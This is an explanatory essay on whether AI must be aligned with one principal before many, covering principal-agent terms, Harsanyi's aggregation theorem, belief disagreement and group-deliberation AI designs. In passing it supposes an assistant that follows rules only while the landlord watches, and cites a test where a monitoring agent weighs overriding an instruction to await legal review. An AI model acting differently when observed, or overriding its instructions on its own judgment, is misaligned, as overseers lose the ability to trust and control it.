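# Must AI be aligned with one principal before many? The logical, engineering and strategic claims

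## What does it mean to say that alignment with one principal must come first?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people want them to. But people want different things, and many researchers hold that AI must serve one person or organization reliably before it serves many people who disagree. This may be a claim about concepts, a prediction about how the technology will develop, or advice about what to work on.

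Suppose Marta lives alone, and an AI assistant runs her heating, orders her groceries and answers her intercom. She has told it to keep the flat comfortable and the bills down. The assistant might put too much weight on the bills and let the bedroom get too cold. It might infer from a week when she had flu that she likes the flat at 24 degrees. Or it might understand her wishes but send the wrong command to the thermostat. In each case, Marta can say what the assistant should have done.

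Now the landlord puts the same assistant in charge of the whole building, where forty households share one boiler and one laundry room. A couple with a newborn want 22 degrees, while the man downstairs wants 18 and a smaller bill. A nurse who works nights wants the washing machines silent until noon, but the families with schoolchildren want to run them at eight. Even if the assistant understood every resident as well as it ever understood Marta, somebody would end up too cold or short of sleep. It could average the temperatures, count votes, follow the house rules, or do whatever the landlord says, but understanding the residents better would not by itself settle which of these it should do.

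The essay *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* illustrates the same difficulty with a domestic robot that works for a mother, a father, an impulsive teenager, a curious toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. The robot cannot always please all five.

### Principals and targets

Alignment researchers have borrowed the terms "principal" and "agent" from economics. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) call the entity that delegates a task the principal and the one that carries it out the agent. A principal is therefore a person or body on whose behalf an AI system acts. Marta and the landlord are both principals, and a company or a government department could be one too. Lawyers have long dealt with agents who answer to several people at once. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, notes that the common law of agency has a category of "coprincipals", and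 that a trustee may have to deal impartially with several beneficiaries.

The target is whatever people intend an AI system to serve or satisfy. For Marta's assistant it might be her wishes. For the building it might be the result of a residents' vote, the written house rules, or a procedure such as drawing lots for the eight o'clock laundry slot. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) defines the term more formally. A policy is a function from situations to the outcomes a system selects, and an alignment target specifies which policy the system should express. Under this definition, the target need not be a set of preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that it should usually consist instead of norms that suit the system's social role, such as the role of a good assistant, and that stakeholders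 have negotiated.

Single-principal alignment means getting an AI system to do reliably what one principal wants. Multi-principal alignment means getting it to act well for several principals whose wishes may conflict. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use both terms to describe a view they criticise, on which aligning an AI with one person means satisfying that person's preferences as far as possible, and aligning it with several people means doing the same for their aggregate preferences. Aggregation means combining several people's judgments or preferences into one ranking or decision; averaging forty thermostat settings is a crude example. One can use the terms without accepting that view. For example, an assistant that keeps the quiet hours in the house rules acts for several principals, but it need not rank anyone's preferences.

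How many principals an AI has depends on who counts as one. The woman across the street, who hears the building's heat pump all night, has delegated nothing to the assistant, but its choices affect her. Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, in which a system pursues goals consistent with its operator's, from social alignment, which considers the welfare of everyone the system affects. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, uses "principal" for both the companies, developers and users involved in the system and the individuals and communities who are only affected by it. The building's assistant could therefore have as its principals the landlord alone, the forty households, or everyone on the street.

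Korinek and Balwit split delegation into steps, each of which can fail. The principal works out the goal and conveys it to the agent, and the agent turns it into action. In their example of a failure in conveying the goal, a man tells his phone assistant at eleven at night to "call Jon", and it calls his boss instead of his brother, who is in his contacts as "Jonathan". They write that all these difficulties recur when a system has to serve society at large, and that the main difference is in determining the goal, because a single operator no longer supplies it.

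Other researchers divide the problem in nearly the same way. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, separate the normative problem of which values AI systems should have from the technical problem of ensuring that the systems act on the intended values. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, take a similar pair of questions from systems engineering: "did I build the right system?" (validation) and "did I build the system right?" (verification). *Constructive Alignment* (2026) distinguishes error in learning one individual's preferences from disagreement between people, which would remain even if nobody's preferences changed.

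None of these pairs matches the distinction between one principal and many exactly. Marta can be unsure what she wants, so a normative question can arise with only one principal. A building assistant that serves forty households can misread the agreed house rules, which is a technical failure with many principals.

### One or many humans, one or many AIs

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) is a long survey of research directions that might lower the risk of human extinction from AI. It classifies cases of delegation by the number of humans and the number of AI systems, in that order. In "single/single" delegation, one human stakeholder delegates to one AI system. The table gives all four categories, using the building as an illustration.

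| | One AI system | Many AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **One human stakeholder** | Single/single: Marta and her assistant | Single/multi: Marta with separate assistants for heating, shopping and the door |
| **Many human stakeholders** | Multi/single: forty households and one building assistant | Multi/multi: forty households, each with its own assistant, bargaining over the boiler |

Single-principal alignment covers the whole top row, though most writing about it concerns the top left cell. Multi-principal alignment is in the bottom row.

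In this scheme, a "single human stakeholder" can also be an institution. Critch and Krueger count an institution as one if it is organised and internally aligned enough for an AI system to model it as one person, and they leave open the research question of when an institution meets that condition. This matters a good deal for any claim that one must come before many. If the residents form an association with a chair and a binding vote, the building moves from the bottom row to the top row, even though the couple with the newborn and the man downstairs disagree as much as before.

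Korinek and Balwit describe the limiting case, in which society has complete, well-defined preferences over every relevant choice and itself creates, runs and fully controls the AI system. Society would then be the operator, and the challenges of social alignment would reduce to those of direct alignment. They offer this as a conceptual benchmark and do not expect anyone to reach it.

Critch and Krueger also have a reason for writing "delegation" where others write "alignment". They think it is at least somewhat clear what it means for one AI system to be aligned with one stakeholder, but considerably less clear what alignment with several should mean.

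### The claim in its authors' words

The plainest statement of the view is in the same survey, at the start of the chapter on single/single delegation, the problem of building one intelligent system that robustly serves the many goals and interests of one human. Critch and Krueger suggest seeing this problem as "the first and simplest prerequisite" if society is to take in very intelligent AI without disaster. If nobody can solve it, they write, more complex interactions among several humans or several AI systems are highly unlikely to go well. They add that if somebody does solve it, the world may need solutions for those more complex cases "in short order".

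They think the problem is urgent because, as soon as one person can delegate effectively to one powerful system, other people will want a share in controlling it, and its makers will have an incentive to copy and sell it.

So the passage states a prerequisite and something like a deadline, but it doesn't recommend which problem researchers should take up first. That recommendation would need a further argument, and Critch and Krueger say in the survey's preface that they do not argue for any particular ranking among the research directions they describe.

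Two years earlier, David Krueger had co-written *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018), which shows the same preference for the simple case, this time as a decision about scope. The paper asks how to create agents that behave as the user intends. In its proposal, the user gives feedback on what the agent does, a reward model learns from that feedback to score the agent's behaviour, and the agent trains by trial and error to earn high scores. The paper describes this as separating what to achieve from how to achieve it.

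Having made that separation, Leike and colleagues group several questions under the name "preference payload": whose preferences the agent should follow, how to combine different users' preferences and trade them off, and when the agent should disobey. They call these questions obviously important but outside the scope of the paper, which considers a single agent and a single user. They say the method is agnostic about the ethical paradigm, the user's preferences and the legal or social framework, so long as people can supply enough feedback, though the payload might change how much feedback is needed. On this account a lab could develop the method with Marta and add the residents' preferences afterwards, but they do not say that it has to work in that order.

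More recent papers keep the form of the argument but change what comes first. Libert and colleagues list proposed targets, from aggregated preferences to negotiated norms, and write that across all of them "one structural prerequisite runs prior": the system's behaviour must express a coherent policy. Its decisions should stay the same when only the wording of a situation changes, and should respond when something relevant to the target changes. This requirement doesn't refer to any single person, so it would apply to both Marta's assistant and the building's assistant.

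They then tested nine leading models in three simulated jobs. In one, an environmental-monitoring agent detects a leak at an industrial plant and has instructions to wait for legal review, but also has evidence that waiting will cause a harmful spill. The researchers worded each scenario five ways, set the stakes at five levels, and ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times per model. Further runs, in which every party and every authority favoured the same option, brought the total to 10,500 per model. The researchers looked for consistency and did not mark either choice in the dilemma as correct. Rewording alone shifted how often a model took a given action by as much as 99 percentage points, and no model behaved coherently across all three jobs.

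Critics of the traditional order have been just as explicit. Kolt writes that researchers have usually framed alignment as getting one agent to pursue one person's goals. Kolt grants that this "single-single" problem remains unsolved, but calls solving it "arguably insufficient". An agent that loyally runs an online shop for its owner might still discriminate unfairly on price, or stock products that do serious environmental damage. LaCroix identifies three separate sources of misalignment (badly specified objectives, unequal information and the question of whose values count) and holds that progress on one does not guarantee progress on another. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025) reverses the order, arguing that to build systems that align with human goals, it is "necessary first" to explore how people form, aggregate and express their preferences, which depends on who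 has a stake in the system.

### Three claims in one sentence

"One principal first" can mean any of the following.

- The logical claim: any AI that reliably serves a multi-principal target thereby reliably serves some specified target.
- The engineering claim: techniques for many principals can be developed only after techniques for one principal work.
- The strategic claim: research effort should go to single-principal alignment first and to multi-principal alignment later.

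The three claims differ in what it would take to find out whether they are true, as a comparison with music lessons shows. "Everyone who plays the violin in a string quartet plays the violin" is a conceptual claim, because the meaning of the words is enough to settle it. Conceptual claims can also be false. "Every quartet player is a soloist" is false because of what "soloist" means. The claim that violinists can learn to play in a quartet only after several years of individual lessons is empirical, meaning that observation or experiment could support or undermine it. Somebody would have to look at how quartet players learned, and perhaps start some beginners in groups. Finally, a school might decide to spend its money on solo lessons first. To defend that decision, it would need both facts about how pupils learn and a view of what the school is for.

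The logical claim is conceptual, the engineering claim is empirical, and the strategic claim combines empirical estimates with values. A single paper can also mix these kinds of claim. Libert and colleagues argue largely from the meanings of "adhering" and "target" that adhering to a target requires a coherent policy, then report an experiment to support their claim that current models lack one.

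| Claim | Kind | What could support it | What could count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | Conceptual | An argument from the meanings of "serve", "reliably" and "target" | A coherent description of an AI that reliably serves a multi-principal target but no specified target |
| Engineering | Empirical | Repeated failure of multi-principal techniques until a single-principal technique works | A multi-principal technique that works while the matching single-principal problem remains open |
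| Strategic | Estimates and values together | Evidence that work on one principal carries over to many, or that it is the more urgent; values that give most weight to the harms it prevents | Evidence that multi-principal work needs an early start, or that delay does lasting damage; values that give most weight to those harms |

Testing the engineering claim against evidence also requires a standard for when a technique "works". Millions of people already get useful help from assistants of the kind that failed the coherence tests, so techniques for one principal have worked for some time if everyday usefulness is the standard. They may still be a long way from producing a system that can be trusted with an irreversible decision. The same piece of history could therefore count for or against the claim, depending on which standard is used.

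The strategic claim depends on several kinds of estimates. Critch and Krueger distinguish a piece of research's effect on later research from the effects of deploying its results. But two people could agree on every such estimate and still give different advice. In online debates about AI risk, some people who expect an uncontrolled AI to kill everyone say the question "aligned with whom?" can wait, because the answer won't matter if everyone is dead. Someone with the same forecast might care more than these people do about a future in which the AI works perfectly but only one party, such as a landlord, has a say in what it does, and so might give different advice.

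## Does serving many people logically require serving one?

Suppose the assistant in Marta's building reliably carries out whatever the residents decide by majority vote. It follows that there is something the assistant reliably carries out. The logical claim is the general version of this remark:

*For every system S and every target T, if T is a multi-principal target and S reliably serves T, then there is some target T′ that S reliably serves.*

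In symbols, with M(T) for "T is a multi-principal target" and R(S, T) for "S reliably serves T":

∀S ∀T [ (M(T) ∧ R(S, T)) → ∃T′ R(S, T′) ]

The proof takes one step, setting T′ equal to T. The residents' vote is a target that the assistant reliably serves, so the assistant reliably serves at least one target. The proof doesn't use the fact that T has several principals.

The formula does not mention a person. Changing its ending to "then there is a person whose wishes S reliably serves" would make it a different claim, and the vote refutes that claim. If three residents vote on three decisions and each is outvoted once, the assistant acts against each resident's wishes a third of the time, even though it follows the result of every vote.

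"One" can mean one target or one person, which makes the two easy to confuse. Critch and Krueger, for instance, define alignment as getting an AI system to behave well by the values of some other entity, which may be one person, an organisation or the entire human race. Under that definition, an AI aligned with eight billion people is aligned with one entity. Korinek and Balwit sort alignment problems by whose goals count, which the logical claim does not specify.

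People who put weight on the logical claim often have something stronger in mind:

- A system that serves a group can serve any one of its members.
- A method that works for every number of principals works for one.
- Whatever target a group has, a single person could have it.

### Can a system that serves the group serve any one member?

An AI that serves many people cannot serve just one of them if its builders made it around one fixed charter. For example, a landlord might install a controller with built-in house rules that forty households negotiated: 20 degrees by day, 17 at night, and a laundry rota. The controller follows these rules exactly, but it has no microphone or app through which residents can tell it what they want. It therefore couldn't serve a nurse who wants silence until noon, even if everybody else moved out.

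A defender might reply that this controller is too simple to matter. A charter for a more capable assistant would have clauses such as "make reasonable allowance for illness", and to apply them the assistant would have to work out what a sick resident needs. That is true, but the assistant can work out what someone needs in order to apply a rule without acting on that person's behalf, just as a judge can understand a defendant without being the defendant's lawyer.

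A better reply is that anyone who can build a system that follows a charter could write a charter with a single clause, "do what the nurse wants". But this reply is about methods for building systems rather than the system in the basement, and it assumes that the method works with any charter. A method that works with twenty explicit rules may do badly with the nurse's wishes, which nobody has written down.

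### What a method for any number of people implies

If a method works for any number of principals, it works for one. A method guaranteed to work only for two or more can also serve one, provided it gives people what they want when they all agree, because one person could enter as two principals.

A solution for any number of people must also work for one person, so the one-person case is solved no later than the general problem. But both may be solved at the same time, so the one-person case need not come first. The rule that a rectangle's area is its length times its width covers squares, but nobody has to learn a rule for squares first. Similarly, a programmer who writes a routine to sort lists of any length does not begin with a routine for lists of one item.

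Serving one person is hard, unlike sorting a list of one item. In *Servant of Many Masters*, a paper about AI systems with several owners, Critch and Russell (2017) warn that the single-principal problem is already very difficult and that researchers should not ignore it. Any general method therefore has to overcome that difficulty, but the entailment doesn't establish whether researchers must do so separately and first. That depends on the techniques. The theory of aggregation did develop from a special case to a more general one, since a result that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 is a corollary of Critch and Russell's main theorem. But mathematicians could have found the two in the other order.

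### Could one person have the group's target?

If a single person could have any target that a group has, multi-principal alignment would be a special case of single-principal alignment. A lab that could build an AI to serve anybody would only need to describe an imaginary person who wanted what the group wanted. The best argument that one person could have any group's target is the theorem in Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955).

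The theorem builds on expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, illustrate the theory with fruit. Suppose you like bananas most and coconuts least, and you assign 1 to a banana and 0 to a coconut. If you are indifferent between getting a strawberry and tossing a fair coin for a banana or a coconut, then a strawberry gets 0.5. If your preferences satisfy the theory's axioms, such numbers exist for everything you might get, and you prefer whichever gamble has the higher probability-weighted average.

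Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, gives the theorem three conditions. The overall ranking of gambles, which here means the group's, obeys the axioms of expected utility theory. Each individual's ranking obeys them too. And the overall ranking respects unanimity: if everyone finds gamble A at least as good as gamble B, so does the group, and if somebody also finds A strictly better, the group does as well. Economists call this last condition the ex ante Pareto principle, "ex ante" because people judge the gambles before they know how these turn out. Harsanyi proved that the group's utility W must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

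W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b

where the weights a₁ to aₙ are positive and b is a constant.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof shows why individual utilities are added. Ann likes apples and Bob likes strawberries, and both rank bananas highest and coconuts lowest. On the group's scale, a banana each is worth 1 and a coconut each is worth 0. To find the value of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, we can compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives both of them their fruit and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Bob his strawberry and Ann a coconut. Each person has an even chance of getting their fruit in either toss, so by the Pareto principle the group must value the two tosses equally. The first toss is worth half the value of giving both their fruit, and the second is worth half the value of giving only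 Ann hers plus half the value of giving only Bob his. The value of giving both their fruit is therefore the sum of the two separate values. If Ann's apple has utility 0.6 for her, Bob's strawberry has 0.8 for him, and each person has a weight of 0.5, the total is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.

W has the form of one person's utility function, because someone who cared about Ann and Bob in those fixed proportions would rank every gamble as the group does. The online essay *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to an AI that serves a whole population. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. Under the theorem's conditions, such an AI maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Philosophers dispute whether this sum measures well-being, and hence whether Harsanyi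 vindicated utilitarianism. Greaves calls the dispute a semantic storm in a teacup. It doesn't matter here, because this section concerns only the form of the AI's target.

One well-known objection comes from the economist Peter Diamond. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, present it with a coin toss. One policy gives a benefit to A on heads and to B on tails, and another gives it to A either way. If A and B have equal weight, both policies have the same total expected benefit, so the group must be indifferent between them. Diamond preferred the first policy because it gives B a fair chance.

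But in an example of Mark Machina's, which Mongin and Pivato also report, a mother with one present and two children would rather draw lots than pick a child. She is one person, and she has the target that Harsanyi's formula excludes. This supports the claim that a group's target is always one that a person could have, but the claim becomes trivial if any possible wish counts. People can want almost anything, including that the residents' vote be final, so a single person could share the group's target, but we could only identify that imaginary person by first settling what the group's target is. The claim has content only if "a target that a person could have" means something narrower, such as a target of the expected-utility form. In that narrower sense it is false, and the trouble starts when people disagree about facts.

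### When Alice and Bob disagree about the facts

Alice and Bob jointly own an AI system that will award a prize. Getting the whole prize is worth 1 to either of them. The system will first observe which of two states the world is in. Alice is 90% sure it is in state 1, and Bob is 90% sure it is in state 2. They have to agree on what the system should do before it observes the state.

Alice and Bob could tell the AI to split the prize evenly, which is worth 0.5 to each, or they could bet by telling it to give the whole prize to whoever was right. Each expects to be right nine times in ten, so the bet is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 to each. Both prefer the bet, so a group target that respects unanimity must rank it higher too.

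The system then has to change the weight it gives each person. If the weights start at 0.5 each and the system observes state 1, it multiplies each weight by the probability that person gave to state 1. Alice's becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The weights are now 9 to 1, and Alice gets everything. If they disagreed in the same way about a second, independent event and Alice was right again, the ratio would be 81 to 1.

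With this prize, fixed equal weights would still allow the bet. Whatever Alice loses, Bob gains, so every division has the same total, and the system might happen to break the tie in favour of the bet. Critch and Russell avoid this tie with an example about a cake. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green, but neither cares about the colour. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20, so the second half adds less than the first.

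| Weight on Alice | What the system does | Worth to Alice in advance | Worth to Bob in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, below 1/3 | Gives Bob the cake | 0 | 30 |
| Fixed, between 1/3 and 2/3 | Splits the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Fixed, above 2/3 | Gives Alice the cake | 30 | 0 |
| Shifts once the colour is known | Gives the cake to whoever was right | 27 | 27 |

At a weight of exactly one third or two thirds, no way of breaking the ties gives both people 27, so no fixed weights work. Critch and Russell's general theorem covers long sequences of observations and actions. They call a policy Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another. To follow such a policy, a system must use Alice's beliefs to judge each action's value to Alice, and Bob's beliefs to judge its value to Bob. It must also multiply each person's starting weight by the probability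 that person's beliefs assigned to everything the system has observed. If Alice and Bob share their beliefs, the multipliers are equal and cancel, leaving Harsanyi's fixed weights.

Someone who cared about Alice and Bob in fixed proportions would have no reason to care nine times as much about Alice because a cake turned out red. Mongin and Pivato set out the general result. If two people want different things but agree on at least one comparison, their group respects unanimity, and all three rankings (theirs and the group's) have the expected-utility form, then the two people must have identical beliefs. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) summarises earlier work as showing that, where beliefs differ, respect for unanimity leads to dictatorship. A single person's target may then fit, but that person is one of the members, and the others'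 aims no longer count. Differences in patience cause a similar problem. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) shows that a system combining the aims of people who discount the future at different rates needs rewards that depend on the past as well as the present situation.

Critch and Russell themselves give a reason to think a single mind could have the group's target. They prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal for Alice and Bob exactly when it is the best policy for one imaginary planner. This planner believes that the toss of a weighted coin has decided whether it is in a world where Alice is right about how things work and only her utility counts, or in one where the same is true of Bob. With a fair coin, a planner who observes state 1 becomes 90% confident of being in Alice's world and gives her the prize.

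The planner would be a peculiar mind, because what it values depends on which world it is in. Mongin and Pivato discuss escapes of this kind and are unconvinced, since the planner's choices no longer determine a unique set of probabilities. Its initial 50% could be a belief about which world is real or a decision to care equally about two people, and no choice it made would show which. The construction also doesn't save an engineer any work. To describe the planner, somebody has to solve the original group problem of working out what Alice and Bob each want, what each believes, and how much weight each should start with.

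Another reply is that the group should never have honoured the bet. Alice and Bob agree on it only because at least one of them has misjudged the odds, which Mongin had earlier named "spurious unanimity". Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, point out that beliefs, unlike tastes, can be wrong. They would count unanimity only where some shared belief could justify everyone's preference. No shared belief can do that in the prize example, because Alice needs state 1 to be more likely than not and Bob needs it to be less likely than not. The system may therefore split the prize.

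Restricting the Pareto principle can restore the one-person form. Mongin and Pivato describe a version that applies only where people agree on the relevant probabilities. Under it, the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and its beliefs are a weighted average of theirs. But averaging can lose information. Suppose two people both give three states probabilities of 49%, 2% and 49% at first. One then learns that the third state is false, and the other learns that the first is false. Between them they know that the second state is true, yet the average of their new beliefs gives it only 4%. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) instead gives society a set of probability assignments, built from combinations of its members' own, rather than Harsanyi's single assignment.

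So a group can keep a target of the one-person form if it is willing to overrule some things all its members want. Critch and Russell are interested in principals who might not accept this, such as two countries choosing between sharing one AI and racing to build their own. Such principals would compare 27 with 20. The bet makes sharing more attractive at the start, but the paper notes that the bet also depends on the loser keeping to the agreement afterwards.

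### Does a negotiation count as a specified target?

This doesn't affect the logical claim, since a target with shifting weights is still a target. Critics object more directly to the word "specified". The online essay *why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* compares a solution to alignment with a paper titled "How to Achieve Permanent Marital Bliss". People manage and renegotiate a marriage for as long as it lasts. If acting well for many people is like that, a system might do it without any identifiable target, which would be a counterexample to the logical claim.

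A defender can answer that a procedure is also a target. "Do what the residents decided at their last meeting" is a complete instruction, although nobody knows what they will decide next winter. If the residents can also change their voting rule, the instruction can include "by the rule then in force". Similarly, Marta's wishes change from week to week, and her assistant can serve them without a list drawn up in advance.

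*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) defines the will of humanity at a given moment as everyone's considered judgments about all possible futures, and represents it as a huge matrix with a row for each person. A system would keep sensing this matrix, predict what each available action would lead to, and take the action whose results fit the matrix best. The instruction to the system could still be definite, even though nobody could ever write the whole matrix down. Even if each person contributed only one item for everyone to judge, and all of humanity spent a year recording a judgment every ten seconds, they would fill in 0.04% of it.

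The target is not yet definite, because something has to turn the matrix into one decision. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that this requires an aggregation function but take no position on which one is right. Suppose that on a cold night thirty households want the boiler turned down to save money and ten would be miserable if it were. Majority rule would turn it down, but a rule that protects the worst-off would not. Both rules use the same matrix, so the system has no single target until someone picks a rule or training on pooled feedback implicitly introduces one. For a target to be specified, therefore, there must be a fact about whether the system served it, whatever the system does, but nobody has to know the right action beforehand.

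Forty households might start negotiating with no voting rule and no idea what they would accept, and still reach an arrangement they are all glad of. If an assistant helped them, a defender could say its target was "an arrangement that they would all endorse". But there may be several such arrangements, and which one the residents endorse may depend on how the assistant ran the meeting. If no standard separates success from failure, the assistant has no target to serve, and the logical claim doesn't apply. The critic has then found a kind of good conduct that the claim doesn't cover, rather than a counterexample to it. If the defender stretches "specified" to cover this case, the claim becomes little more than a tautology.

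### Does every part have to be reliable?

A collection of AIs can be more reliable than its members, so requiring the whole arrangement to work "reliably" does not imply that each AI in it must be reliable, or that individually aligned systems must come first. Critch and Krueger's term "AI system" covers any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether these cooperate or compete. Suppose the building has three temperature sensors, each wrong one time in ten, and the boiler follows the majority. If the sensors fail independently, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time.

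In other arrangements, by contrast, errors can add up across steps. Konya and colleagues list five capabilities that their kind of system needs: it must sense what people want, identify possible actions, predict their effects, assess how well those effects match what people want, and carry out the chosen action. They expect any real system only to approximate each one. If each step succeeded independently 95% of the time, and any single failure spoiled the result, the whole system would succeed about 77% of the time.

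The defender can reasonably reply that the sensors fail independently, while copies of one AI model may not. Forty assistants from the same training run can share a flaw that makes most of them wrong at once. Something also has to count the votes, and if it miscounts, the extra sensors don't help. So at least one component must do the narrow job of counting reliably, but it can do that without being aligned with anyone.

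Reliable parts don't guarantee a reliable whole either. If forty households sharing a boiler each had a perfectly loyal assistant, all the assistants might call for heat at once on a winter morning and trip the boiler. Critch and Krueger cite the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which resulted from competing parties' use of trading algorithms. Serving each person separately is therefore different from serving them all together, and neither entails the other.

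### What the logical claim rules out

Asking more people what an AI system should do does not solve the problem of getting the system to do it. If an apartment building's AI assistant misinterprets commands, or follows the rules only while the landlord is watching, a fairer vote on the rules won't help, because the assistant won't carry out the result. Building an AI that reliably pursues a goal on everyone's behalf therefore requires solving that problem too.

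But the specified target need not be what one person wants. Logically, a lab could learn to make systems follow a charter before it learned to make them follow an individual, or it could learn both at the same time with the same method. An argument for researching alignment with one principal first therefore needs a further premise about how hard the different targets are and whether the techniques for one carry over to the others.

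## Do techniques for many principals depend on techniques for one?

According to the engineering claim, researchers can develop techniques for many principals only after techniques for one principal work. But "depend" could mean at least four things for a lab that has worked on Marta's assistant and now wants to build one for the forty households.

- The building's assistant might run Marta's technique as a component, once per household, and combine the results.
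- It might contain nothing of Marta's, but its builders might need knowledge they gained from her case, such as how far people's complaints about the cold match the temperatures they choose.
- The two projects might need the same tools for training a model, testing it and interpreting what goes on inside it.
- The two problems might merely resemble each other, so that work on one neither helps nor delays work on the other.

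| Dependence | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Component | The group method fails when engineers remove or spoil the one-person part | A group method works as well without that part |
| Knowledge | Builders of group methods stay stuck until a finding arrives from one-person work | Builders make the same finding while working with groups |
| Tools | Improving the tool improves results for one person and for groups | A tool that works for one person does nothing for groups |
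| Resemblance only | Progress on one problem leaves the other where it was | Progress on one speeds up the other |

A shared tool has to exist before either project can finish, but researchers can develop it while working on either one. A resemblance between the projects doesn't require doing one before the other. Components and knowledge remain as possible reasons for starting with one principal, but even a necessary component need not come from an earlier project, just as a manufacturer can design a car and its engine together.

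### Three designs taken apart

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system of language models that helps small groups find common ground on political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each participant privately writes a paragraph giving their opinion. One model drafts many possible group statements. A second, the personalised reward model, predicts from each paragraph how its writer would rank the drafts. A voting rule then combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The participants criticise the winning statement, and the system produces a revised version in the same way.

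*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a process for producing a short list of statements, rather than one, meant to represent a population's different opinions in proportion. The process uses a language model to predict how highly a given person would rate a given statement (a discriminative query) and to generate the statement that a given number of people within some group would rate most highly (a generative query). With 100 people and five statements, the process looks for a statement that suits 20 people, sets those 20 aside, and repeats the search among the remaining 80.

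In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) used public input to train an AI model without modelling any individual participant. They adapted Constitutional AI, a method for training a model to follow a list of written principles, called its constitution. As *C3AI* (2025) summarises the process, members of the public voted on guidelines for AI behaviour. The researchers used the votes to select guidelines, grouped them and rewrote them by hand as principles, and then fine-tuned a model on the result.

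| Design | Step | What it needs from the one-person case |
|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | Draft statements | Nothing specific to one person |
| | Predict each participant's ranking | Prediction of one person's preferences |
| | Apply the voting rule | Nothing |
| | Revise after criticism | The same kind of prediction again |
| Generative social choice | Predict a person's rating | Prediction of one person's preferences |
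| | Find people who could agree | Information about each person, then a comparison across people |
| | Write a statement for them | Nothing specific to one person |
| | Set aside the people it suits | The predicted ratings |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Hold a public vote | Nothing, since people vote for themselves |
| | Turn the results into principles | Nothing |
| | Train a model on the principles | A training method that would also work on one author's principles |

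Konya and colleagues' matrix of everyone's judgments would take humanity far too long to fill in by hand. The first two designs, the Habermas Machine and generative social choice, use prediction to fill in a small matrix of this kind, as *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out.

### How good must the predictions be?

The predictions matter in the Habermas Machine, at least. In a follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report that when the team removed parts of the system to test them, the predicted rankings and the voting rule together contributed most to producing statements that groups endorsed. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker (2022) had similarly found that a predecessor of the machine did significantly worse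 without its final ranking step. When that study left out some people's opinions without telling them, those people were more likely to dissent from the result.

The whole system did reasonably well. In 75 groups of six, one member acted as a mediator and wrote statements for the others, with a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement over the mediator's 56% of the time. In other groups, agreement rose by about eight percentage points after people used the machine, but did not change when they only read one another's opinions. The groups had at most five discussants, all from the UK, the mediators were not professionals, and nobody had to carry out what the statements said.

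So the machine depends on a component that models one person at a time. Reward modelling already existed, but Tessler and colleagues trained this component on the rankings that participants gave during the group task, rather than taking it from a finished one-person project. It also beat a much larger general-purpose model that had no such training. At least in that comparison, waiting for a better general-purpose assistant would not have supplied the component.

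Fish and colleagues tested their predictions by asking 100 US residents about abortion policy and having each person rate five example statements from 0 ("very poorly" captures my view) to 6 ("exceptionally"). They then hid one rating at a time and asked GPT-4o to predict it from the person's other answers. The predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. When two true ratings differed, the model ordered them correctly 86.7% of the time. These predictions were good enough for the pilot. When the researchers matched a fresh sample of 100 people to the five resulting statements, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

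The researchers had more trouble grouping people than predicting individuals. To answer a generative query, the language model had to find a set of people who could agree and then write a statement for them. It wrote well once it had the set but struggled to find one, so the researchers used a clustering algorithm for that step. A lab that studied only Marta would never have met this problem, even if it learned everything about her, because one person doesn't need to be grouped.

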